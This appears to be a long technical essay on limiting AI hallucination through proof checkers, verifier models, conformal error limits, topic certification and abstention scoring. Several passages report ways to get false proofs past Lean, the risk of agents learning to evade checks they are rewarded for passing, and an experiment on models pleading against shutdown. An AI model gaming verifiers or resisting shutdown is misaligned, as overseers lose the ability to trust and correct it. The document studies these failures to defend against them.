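Suppose a generator's candidates are right with probability p. A checker accepts a share a of the wrong candidates and a share b of the right ones. Among the accepted candidates, the share that is wrong is

(1 − p)a / ((1 − p)a + pb)

For an exact checker, a is zero, so the whole expression is zero for any p above zero. A poor generator then makes the system slower but no less accurate. If the checker accepts every correct candidate, the system needs 1/p attempts on average.

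The table compares an exact checker with an imperfect one that accepts 5% of wrong candidates and 95% of right ones. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidates that are right | Average attempts with exact checker | Wrong among accepted, exact checker | Wrong among accepted, imperfect checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 | 0% | 84% |
| 50% | 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 99% | about 1 | 0% | 0.05% |

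The imperfect checker works well only when the generator is rarely wrong. On hard problems, where most candidates are wrong, the few wrong ones that the checker accepts can outnumber the right ones. The formula also assumes that a stays fixed. A generator that keeps producing candidates until one passes, or that developers train to pass, may arrive at the kinds of error that the checker misses, which raises a.

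### Someone still has to read the statement

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement."

For Fermat's theorem this is a small problem, because the statement takes one line. Humans wrote that line, and a program called comparator confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can name a complicated statement "TheRiemannHypothesis", whatever it means, but explains that Mathlib's maintainers have checked the library's statements of famous theorems. A reader who trusts Mathlib's definitions can therefore rely on the Fermat result without reading the other 13 million lines.

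Even a one-line formal statement can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. The statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any proof of it, so trying to prove it would eventually expose the mistake.

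The more dangerous mistakes make a theorem easier to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum. In a faithful translation, some point has a value at least as high as every other point's. If a translator swaps the order of "some" and "every", the statement becomes that for every point, some point has a value at least as high. This is trivially true because each point can be paired with itself. Lean would accept a short proof of it, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name would think the harder result had been proved.

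Checking the statement of the classification of finite simple groups takes much more reading. Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions behind it, including those of all 26 sporadic groups, the exceptions that belong to no infinite family. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because most wrong definitions would make the theorem false. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list and no proof could exist. A definition that was too broad could still allow a proof, so human review is still worthwhile, though the 5,600 lines are only about one in 7,700 of the total.

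Sometimes the Lean code covers a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean files. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it had, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume so.

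Models can translate ordinary language into Lean, but not yet reliably enough to replace the reader. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. The best-known test of a translation is whether Lean accepts it as well formed, and an agent with access to tools passed for 87.2% of the statements. Two AI judges from different model families accepted only 57.7% as faithful. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since a human audit found that the judges reject some faithful translations, but many well-formed translations clearly have the wrong meaning.

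Translation can also hide the errors a checker should find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged its handling unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). A common cause was the software repairing Lean code that failed to compile because of a student's small slip. The checker then approved something the student had not written. A hospital that translated an AI-written note into formal claims before checking them would face the same risk.

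Some mistakes are already in the source before translation. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists causes such as misplaced brackets, conventions the source leaves unstated, and typographical errors that spread through the literature as authors copied one another. Lean cannot detect any of these if the resulting statement is provable.

### Bugs in the checker

An exact checker is a program and can have faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a bug in Lean's kernel, fixed in July 2026, that allowed specially written code to prove any statement, including false ones. Someone had already used the bug, with AI assistance, to produce a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to the Lean team's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a fix followed one hour after the bug was reported.

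A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But the bug's discoverer showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Independent checkers therefore help a great deal against accidental errors, but somewhat less against deliberate attempts to get a false proof accepted.

Careless use of Lean is a more ordinary danger. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean marks as checked. The security company exploited a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different result from its logical definition. The kernel worked correctly, but the proof used an extra axiom that accepts the compiled code's result. Listing the proof's axioms in Lean immediately reveals the extra one. The Fermat formalisation uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and Anthropic ran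 it through both comparator and nanoda.

The Lean Language Reference recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. This is sensible because an agent rewarded for passing a check may learn to get around it. Still, a random mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger a bug in Lean's kernel, so a checked proof is far less likely to be wrong than a model's unchecked prose.

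### Supplying sources but leaving the output free

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard remedy for hallucination in commercial products. A program searches a set of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers in its own words. The passages make a correct answer more likely, but the permitted set A(x) still contains every possible text.

In 2024, after some vendors had advertised legal citations free of hallucination, Stanford researchers tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The newer GPT-5 system that Das and colleagues tested on European data protection law still had faulty content in about a fifth of its answers. Adding a search program to a strong model therefore doesn't rule out unsupported claims. The similar rates don't mean there was no progress,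 because the two studies asked different questions and counted errors differently.

Results can be much better when the right source is certain to be in the prompt. Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, asked Llama 3.3-70B the same 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials. They gave it the trial's title alone, the full raw record from the official registry, or a structured summary they had prepared.

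| Source in the prompt | Supported | Contradicted (hallucination) | Neither | Judge inconsistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title only | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Raw record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Prepared summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The model hallucinated about a twelfth as often with the summary as with the raw record, so the form of a source matters as well as its content. But 0.3% is only four or five of 1,500 answers. The judge was another copy of Llama 3.3-70B, and it compared answers with the researchers' own database, which probably favoured the summaries. Another 16% of the answers from the raw record were in the unclear "neither" column, and unsupported answers like these can be hallucinations too.

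Even at a 0.3% error rate, a service that gives 1,000 such answers a day would give about three false ones. The design doesn't rule these out, because the model can ignore a passage, misread it or add something from memory.

### Verifiers that learned to judge

Developers often add a second model that compares each claim with the sources. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 wrote an answer, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini split it into claims and compared each with five retrieved passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claim that GPT-4.1-mini marked as refuted, in up to three rounds. The researchers ran all 160 questions three times with each of four search methods, which gave 1,920 final answers.

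Of the 606 claims that the verifier flagged in its first checks, 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were the verifier's own errors, so counting every flag as a hallucination would have given about twice the true number.

The verifier also missed many errors. With any one search method, a single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 confirmed errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Each run seems to have started from a freshly written answer, so some of the errors it appeared to miss may not have been in that answer. But the 59 include only errors that the system flagged at some point, so any that it never flagged would lower the true share.

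A physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. After weighting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That is about 450 of the 14,274 claims the verifier accepted, more than the 284 wrong claims it caught. The interval is so wide that the verifier might have caught most of the errors or missed three quarters of them.

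The researchers report that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, contained genuine errors, but that count covers only claims that the verifier still refuted at the end. Errors that the verifier accepted probably also reached the final answers, because the system was designed to rewrite only refuted claims. If so, there was roughly one undetected error for every four answers. The five accepted errors that the physician found were close to correct, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

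The verifier also rejected some correct claims, which the writing model sometimes replaced with wrong ones. Corrections introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the researchers counted in final answers. An exact checker would not have rejected the correct claims, so it would not have led the model to replace them.

A stronger second verifier helped only partly. GPT-5.4 rejected 82% of the true hallucinations the first verifier had flagged, but it also rejected 113 of the 235 claims the first had flagged by mistake. Its errors overlapped heavily with the first model's, the same problem Butler and Finelli described for separately written programs. Disagreement between the two verifiers was more useful, because among claims the first had accepted, 27% of those the second rejected were wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. A hospital could therefore send the disputed claims to a physician first.

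A verifier that uses no language model can still make mistakes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that breaks clinical summaries and patient records into short statements and compares them by fixed rules for numbers, dates and negation. It gives the same verdict every time, but its precision was 89% and its recall 82%. Even if the rules are exact, the checker can introduce errors when it turns a doctor's sentences into statements that the rules can compare.

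An imperfect verifier can still support a statistical limit on the error rate if developers measure its mistakes on suitable data. This limit doesn't establish that any particular answer is right.

### Which tasks have an exact checker

A task has an exact checker if someone can define correctness in a form that a program can test. Mathematics and parts of software engineering meet this condition, but general factual claims mostly do not. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works related to formal methods and fact-checking and found none that formally specifies how to turn a public claim into a checkable one. For example, "crime is rising" has to become a statement about particular offences, places and years before anyone can check it against a database. This is the same problem as translating a theorem into Lean, but without an agreed set of definitions.

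Most high-stakes work has some parts that a program can check exactly and others that it can't.

| Task | What a program can check exactly | What still needs judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical proof | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Safety-critical software | Whether the code meets a formal specification, given a proof | Whether the specification covers everything that matters |
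| Drug dosing | Whether the dose is within the listed limits for the recorded age and weight | Whether the record is right and the drug suits the patient |
| Legal brief | Whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the case supports the argument |
| Clinical summary | Whether a copied test result matches the record | Whether the summary is fair and leaves out nothing important |
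| Diagnosis or legal strategy | Very little | Nearly everything |

It is easy to check whether a cited case exists by searching a complete legal database, so courts should not be seeing invented citations at all. Experienced judges can disagree about whether a case supports an argument, and no program can settle that exactly.

How people organise the work also affects how much of it a program can check. If a discharge letter mentions a dose in the middle of a paragraph, a checker first has to extract the drug, amount and frequency, and it can get any of them wrong. If the doctor's software stores these as separate fields and copies them into the letter, a program can compare them with the prescription directly. A person still has to read the paragraph explaining why the doctor changed the dose.

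## Filtering and refusing answers under a statistical error limit

A program can compare a dose with the prescription, but it can't check exactly whether a paragraph gives the right reason for changing the dose. For text like this, a developer can measure a system's errors on labelled examples and use them to limit how often it errs later. The system stays within the limit by deleting doubtful claims, discarding whole answers or abstaining.

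### How conformal factuality works

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that turns unreliable confidence scores into a limit on the error rate. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted it to long answers from language models in 2024 and called the result conformal factuality. The procedure, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, has five steps:

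1. A model answers n calibration questions, and a program splits each answer into single claims.
2. A scorer gives every claim a confidence score, and people or a stronger model label every claim true or false.
3. For each answer, a program finds the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or zero if the answer has none.
4. The developer sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error limit.
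5. When a new question arrives, the system deletes every claim that scores at or below the chosen threshold and joins the rest into a text.

With 100 calibration answers and a limit of 5%, the position is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, which the developer rounds up to pick the 96th threshold. Suppose that threshold is 0.88. The table shows how it affects a new answer about the blood thinner warfarin, using invented scores.

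| Claim | Score | True? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warfarin makes blood clot less easily | 0.97 | yes | kept |
| Patients on warfarin need regular blood tests | 0.92 | yes | kept |
| Vitamin K weakens its effect | 0.86 | yes | deleted |
| Adding aspirin carries no extra risk | 0.55 | no | deleted |

The new answer also has a lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims, though nobody knows what it is. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, this threshold is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions among all 101 answers. With probability 96/101, or about 95.05%, it is one of the lowest 96, and then the deletion removes every false claim. In general,

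P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee holds for any model, however poor the scores. Poor scores raise the threshold, so the system deletes more true claims. The guarantee requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. The labels also have to be correct, because a false claim labelled as true never raises the threshold.

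The number of labelled answers determines how strict the limit can be. With n labelled answers, the smallest α that lets the system keep any claims is 1/(n + 1), or about 1% for 100 answers. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 labelled answers. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest score of any false claim in them, so one false claim with a very high score could cause the system to delete nearly everything it writes afterwards.

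### An average over prompts

The 5% limit applies to the error rate across all prompts combined. Suppose nine prompts in ten are easy and the rest are hard, and that after filtering, 1% of answers to the easy prompts and 41% of answers to the hard ones still contain a false claim. The overall rate is 5%, so the guarantee holds, but it offers little protection to someone who asks a hard question, such as one about a rare disease.

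The limit also applies to the average error rate over the calibration samples that the developer might have drawn. With 100 calibration answers, there is about a 44% chance that the chosen threshold has a true error rate above 5%, and a 5% chance that the rate is above 8.9%. More calibration answers narrow this spread. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, explain that such guarantees are more useful for deciding whether to deploy a system across a population than for judging whether a particular output is safe.

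In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) measured how much the error rate can vary by subject. They collected 300 long answers on each of eight kinds of subject and set a single filtering threshold for all of them, aiming for 95% of answers to contain no false claim. After filtering, 97.8% of Mistral 7B's answers about inventions met that standard, but only 90.6% of its answers about landmarks did. This means 9.4% of the landmark answers contained a false claim, nearly twice the 5% limit.

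Conformal factuality limits the share of answers that contain any false claim, whereas Prinster and colleagues also limit the share of retained claims that are false. On a set of medical questions, their method kept this second share at or below the target and retained at least as many true claims as the older methods they tried, often many more. But a 5% limit on claims is much weaker than a 5% limit on answers, because a system that writes 20 claims per answer could meet the limit on claims with one false claim in every answer.

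### Answers with little left in them

Deleting claims lowers the error rate partly by making answers shorter. Rubashevskii and colleagues also tried a looser target that allowed one answer in five to contain a false claim. Even then, the single threshold removed about 82% of the correct claims in Mistral 7B's answers and 81% of those in Gemma 3 12B's. On average, four or five claims per answer remained.

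The main cause was that the scores, which came from the models' own token probabilities, were poor at distinguishing false claims from true ones. On a measure of how well scores pick out false claims, the best of six methods reached 0.36 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.19 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. If many false claims score higher than true ones, a threshold that removes most false claims also removes most true ones.

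Chen and colleagues found that filtering removed much of the content of answers, even when the model writing them had a reference text that the researchers assumed was sufficient to answer the question. They used 13 open models from four families, with 135 million to 117 billion parameters, and took tasks from three benchmarks covering biographies, competition mathematics and questions that people had typed into a search engine. They set targets from 75% to 95%. At the high targets, all the scoring methods kept few of the true claims, and the filter often left an empty or nearly empty answer.

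Larger scorers did not reliably help. Filtering with the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, left enough correct information to answer the question about as often as filtering with the 32-billion-parameter one. A small classifier that judges whether the reference text supports a claim matched or beat the language models that rated claims, and by the paper's estimates it needs about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b.

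By convention, an empty answer counts as factual, so the error rate among the answers given can be as high as α divided by the coverage. For example, if a system returns nothing for 40% of questions, a 5% limit over all questions allows errors in up to 8.3% of the answers people read. Chen and colleagues therefore propose reporting how often anything remains after filtering, and how often what remains is enough to answer the question.

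### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

A hospital's questions change as new drugs arrive, and its supplier may replace the model. Either change can break exchangeability. Chen and colleagues tested a change of model by calibrating the filter on 50 human-labelled examples written by GPT-4 and then applying it to the output of smaller open models. For comparison, they also calibrated it on 50 queries answered by the model under test. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics. Some scorers kept the share above the target in one setting by deleting many more true claims, but they behaved differently with other models.

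Fifty examples is a small sample, so chance probably explains some of the variation. The test with distractors (planted false claims) gives clearer evidence. Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each answer with false ones that the model rated as claims it could have written. As the share of distractors rose, factuality dropped sharply below the target.

An example shows why the drop can be so steep. Suppose five of an answer's 20 true claims become falsehoods, and each falsehood has a 10% chance of passing the threshold. The chance that at least one passes is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

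Adding distractors to the calibration data restored the guarantee, but only if their share of the claims was at least roughly as high as in the new answers. When distractors made up 25% of the claims in the new answers but only 10% in the calibration answers, factuality stayed far below the target. When both had 25%, the filter met its target but left many more answers empty.

Replacing a quarter of all true claims is a harsh test that deliberately breaks the theorem's assumption, so the failure does not contradict the theorem. It is more worrying that the scorers could not distinguish plausible falsehoods from facts even when given the reference text. A new subject on which the model confidently makes things up would cause a similar failure, and a hospital would find out only by continuing to label answers after deployment.

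### Thresholds that depend on the question

Rubashevskii and colleagues address the uneven error rates by adjusting the threshold to each prompt. They split the labelled answers into two groups and use one to train a small network, which predicts from the prompt how high the uncertainty threshold can be before the answer includes a false claim. They use the other group to calibrate one correction to all the predictions. The overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, because the correction comes from answers that the network was not trained on.

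At the 95% target, this raised the result for landmarks from 90.6% to 94.7%. The average gap between a category's result and the target fell from 1.87 to 0.59 percentage points. However, the method saves little content. At the 80% target, it deleted 82.0% of Mistral 7B's correct claims, compared with 82.2% for the single threshold. It mostly moves deletions from subjects where the filter was too strict to those where it was too lenient.

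*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) cites proofs that no method can guarantee an error rate for every individual prompt from finite data without extra assumptions. Intuitively, a developer has no data on how often the model errs on a prompt they have never seen. Ye and colleagues instead guarantee the error rate given chosen features of the prompt, such as an estimate of its difficulty.

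The guarantee also applies to a set of answers rather than to each one. Their system generates several answers and returns a set that should contain at least one correct answer, so the others may be false. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems. The system chose from five answers per problem, and the target was for 95% of sets to contain a correct one. The researchers sorted the problems into five equal groups by difficulty.

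| Method | All problems | Worst group | Answers returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One threshold for all problems | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Threshold depends on difficulty | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| Fixed number of top answers | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |

The adjusted threshold greatly improves the result for the worst group and halves the size of the set. That group's 88.5% is still well below 95%, because the theorem covers smooth functions of difficulty, not these particular groups. Returning only the top answer (last row) did nearly as well on the worst group and better overall, and the reader didn't have to choose between answers. But on harder trivia questions with a target of 80%, this simple rule did much worse on its weakest group than the best adjusted method (69.7% against 76.3%), so the adjusted thresholds can still be useful.

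### Drawing whole answers instead of deleting claims

Deleting claims can make the remaining ones invalid or misleading. If a filter removes the second step of a calculation, the third no longer follows, and if it removes an exception to a rule, the rule becomes misleading. In *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) therefore require each retained claim to be true and to follow from the ones before it. When a step fails their checks, the system goes back and generates another. They report 91.7% scientific validity with an error limit of 10%. Their scores warrant some caution because the paper gives GPT-4's result on the main physics benchmark as both 43.5% and 45.8%.

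A simpler alternative is to accept or reject answers as a whole. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) draw 20 answers to each question and multiply together the confidence scores of each answer's claims. An answer with ten claims that each score 0.97 gets 0.74. The system then picks at random among the answers whose product reaches a calibrated threshold, with abstention as one of the options. If a share s of the answers reaches the threshold, the system abstains with probability

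β / (β + (1 − β)s)

where β is a weight that the developer chooses. With β = 0.1, the value in their experiments, the system abstains 10% of the time if all 20 answers pass, 31% if five pass, and always if none do.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared drawing whole answers with deleting claims, using Llama 3.3 70B on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. On mathematics, deletion left many solutions incomplete once the target reached about 60%. Drawing whole answers caused a slower decline, and the solutions the system did return became more complete as the target rose. This is a substantial improvement because an incomplete proof is of little use.

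The results for biographies were less favourable. When abstentions counted towards the average, the AI judge preferred answers with many deletions to abstentions. Of the answers the abstaining system returned, a slightly smaller share were entirely true than with deletion. Both methods kept errors within the limit over all questions, but abstentions count as error-free. A system can therefore stay within the limit by abstaining on the hardest questions, without making the answers people read any safer.

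### A risk budget for each question

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, tries to limit the error rate for one question at a time. The developer sets a risk budget ε for the question, and the system generates answers one after another while an automatic verifier judges each. After n answers, it compares the share that failed with the budget, allowing for a margin of error

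r = √( ln(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion, 5% in the experiments. If the share of failures plus r is at most ε, the system stops and gives the user the next answer it generates. If the share minus r is above ε, it abstains. It also abstains if it reaches a maximum number of samples without a conclusion.

The samples all concern the same question, so the result applies to that question and is not an average over easy and hard prompts. However, this requires a very large number of samples. The table compares how many a question needs if no answer ever fails with how many are needed in a test whose size the developer fixes in advance.

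| Risk budget | Samples with this margin | Samples in a fixed-size test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 17 | 6 |
| 10% | 296 | 29 |
| 1% | about 32,300 | 299 |
| 0.01% | about 353 million | about 30,000 |

Mohandas used an error budget of 40%, far too high for a hospital, and at most 40 samples per question. The system answered all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. The paper reports an average of 9.3 samples for the easy questions, but with these settings the formula requires at least 17 before the system can answer. The experiment therefore doesn't seem to have followed the stated procedure exactly, and it is weak evidence for the guarantee.

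A deeper problem is that the guarantee relies on a verifier. If the verifier were exact, the system could check each answer before returning it and would not need a risk budget. If the verifier makes mistakes, the guarantee limits how often the verifier rejects answers, which may differ from how often they are false. A model that gives the same wrong dose every time would pass if the verifier wrongly accepted that dose. The theorem also assumes independent samples, so it is not useful for greedy decoding, which produces the same answer each time.

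### Keeping a model on its topic

Some guarantees hold for every prompt, including those an attacker writes. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, by Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), describes a way to stop, for example, a health chatbot from helping with tax fraud. Their algorithm, VALID, uses a small guide model G trained only on text about the permitted topic.

A large model L writes an answer y of N tokens to a prompt x. The system accepts the answer only if

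L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

where k sets how strict the test is. The guide calculates the probability of the answer without seeing the prompt. If the answer fails, L tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system abstains.

The guarantee follows in two steps. If an answer fails the test, the system never returns it. If it passes, L writes it with probability at most 2^(kN) × G(y) on each attempt, and there are at most T attempts. So for every prompt,

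P(system returns y) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The right-hand side does not contain the prompt, so no wording of the prompt can raise it. With k = 2, T = 1 and an answer of 20 tokens, the bound is (4 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁸, if the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.3, the bound is 1.2²⁰, which is above 1 and restricts nothing. Off-topic answers should resemble the first case and on-topic answers the second.

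For medical questions, Emde and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the large model. The guide had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 questions and answers on medical research. They used general-knowledge questions and answers as the unwanted outputs. With a single attempt, they could bound the probability of each unwanted answer in the test set at 1 in 100,000 while rejecting 15% of good medical answers.

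| Bound on each unwanted answer | Score on PubMedQA |
| --- | --- |
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

PubMedQA is a benchmark of questions about medical research. The system scored a point only if the large model chose the right answer and the system accepted a correct reference answer to the same question. The score therefore combines two separate tests and does not measure the accuracy of answers the system wrote itself.

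The bound applies to each string separately. Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one unwanted answer a year. That is low enough for one particular string, but the probabilities of different strings add up. If there are a billion ways to word a guide to tax fraud, a bound of 10⁻⁵ on each does not rule out that the system returns one of them every time. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the sum over all unwanted answers, so they use the worst case in a finite test set. An unwanted answer outside that set could have a higher bound.

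More importantly for hallucination, the certificate covers an answer's topic, not its truth. Emde and colleagues warn that the guide may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings. "Take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" are both medical text, so the guide may assign them similar probabilities. Because the guide isn't given the question, it would also accept "once a year" as an answer about tax returns even if the user had asked how often to shower. Certifying truth would require a guide that assigns false medical statements a far lower probability than true ones, but a guide has no basis for doing this when the facts are missing from its training text.

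Prinster and colleagues use a similar comparison with a trusted model, but they calibrate the cut-off on labelled outputs. This cut-off caps the new model's probability for each output at a multiple of the trusted model's. They tested the method on a simplified version of the search for useful biological sequences. Without the cap, more than 80% of the new model's proposals soon violated the constraints, while the method kept violations near the chosen limit. It could limit falsehoods in the same way if someone labelled them. However, it assumes that the trusted model already stays within the limit, and finding such a model is the main difficulty when the limit is a hallucination rate of 1 in 10,000.

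### Making a wrong answer cost more than no answer

Filters and certificates act on a finished model, but developers can also train the model itself to abstain. Whether it learns to do so depends on how they score its answers. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or wrong one. A student who guesses when unsure will, on average, outscore an equally knowledgeable student who leaves blanks. Most benchmarks use this scoring, so training a model to do well on them rewards guessing.

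They propose instead deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds t. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, 3 points to 75%, 9 points to 90% and 99 points to 99%.

If the model follows the rule and its confidence is accurate, each answer it gives has less than a 1 − t chance of being wrong. Conformal factuality cannot offer this limit for individual answers, but the method here assumes that the model's confidence is accurate and does not guarantee it.

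Filtering and refusing answers to meet an error limit reduces coverage. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, a model has a 99.9% chance of being right on each of 500, 95% on each of 200, 70% on each of another 200, and 30% on each of the last 100. The table shows the expected results of four policies. All the numbers are invented.

| Model answers if its confidence is | Coverage | Wrong, of answers given | Score without penalty | Score with 9-point penalty |
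| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anything | 100% | 14.1% | 860 | −405 |
| Above 50% | 90% | 7.8% | 830 | 195 |
| Above 90% | 70% | 1.5% | 690 | 595 |
| Above 99% | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 495 |

Without a penalty, the policy with the most errors scores highest. With the 9-point penalty, the best policy is to answer only when confidence is above 90%, which matches the formula. A developer can use the same points as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that training favours abstention whenever the expected reward from answering is negative.

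Artificial Analysis already scores its factual recall test this way, subtracting one point for each wrong answer, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. The shares of right and wrong answers from late 2026 can also be used to rank the models under a stricter target.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, 1-point penalty | Score, 9-point penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | −29 |
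| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 53 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 30 |

Under the stricter rule, the model that scored highest under the test's own rule falls below zero, and the model that scored lowest comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is about three points. A user who considers a mistake worse than that would be better off with Gemini 4 Argon, even though it answers fewer questions. The shares of wrong answers could be off by about a percentage point because they come from rounded scores, and the 9-point penalty multiplies that error by nine. Models might also abstain more often if they were told about the 9-point penalty.

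A 99.9% target requires checking that the model is right 99.9% of the time when it reports that level of confidence. By the rule of three, this takes about 3,000 graded answers without an error, all to questions on which the model was that confident. A hospital would need separate samples for children's doses and rare diseases to rely on the figure there. It could instead choose the cut-off from labelled questions, without assuming that the model's confidence estimates are accurate, but the error limit would again be an average over all the questions in the sample.

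## Whether a different architecture would hallucinate less

Some researchers think the problem is the basic design of autoregressive models, which filters, error limits and penalties for wrong answers don't change. An autoregressive model commits to each token before it has written the rest of the answer. It stores facts in the same weights as grammar and everything else, so nobody can look up a single fact there and correct it. Next-token training also doesn't check whether a statement is true.

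### The case for replacing it

LeCun is the best-known critic. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) lists factual errors among the "stupid mistakes" of language models and says the models cannot plan their answers. PPC Land quotes a stronger claim from his 2025 seminar, that such models "cannot be made factual". One of his reasons is the argument that errors multiply with every token. LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss others in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation. A pure language model does not search among possible answers before giving one. Developers also cannot fine-tune it on every question people might ask, so it talks nonsense on some of the rare ones.

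LeCun wants to build world models, which let a system plan by predicting the state that follows from an action. Brown University (2026) reports that he sees the language-model approach as essentially a dead end, and that his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion. But much of his argument concerns video. Nobody can write down a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames, so he wants models to predict an abstract summary of the scene instead. He accepts that text mostly avoids this problem because the number of possible next words is finite. His argument for world models is therefore stronger for robots than for reducing false statements in text.

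Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* that the transformer architecture causes hallucination. They draw on the philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue that human understanding rests on a lived sense of time, mood and purpose, while a transformer only relates tokens to other tokens. A model asked how Galileo influenced Aristotle may therefore write a fluent answer, even though Aristotle died almost two thousand years before Galileo was born. They expect search tools and further training to hide such errors but never remove the cause.

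Autoregressive models can decline to answer in practice, since "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other. In OpenAI's comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the questions. This contradicts a central premise of the argument, that the architecture gives a model no way to defer or decline.

The evidence is also thin. It consists of seven single outputs from GPT-4 and an experiment on twelve models. The experiment measured how often the models pleaded against being shut down, not how often they stated falsehoods. Ackermann and Emanuilov propose "truth-constrained" architectures with built-in rules about time order, causes and the uses of objects, but they have not built one. They also propose rewarding a model for withholding an answer, which needs no new architecture.

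### Filling in blanks instead of writing left to right

Diffusion language models are the most developed alternative. Most of them are also transformers, so they avoid LeCun's objection to left-to-right writing but not the objection to transformers. In training, a program hides random tokens in a text and the network learns to restore them. To write an answer, the system works as follows:

1. It starts with a row of blanks, for example 128 of them.
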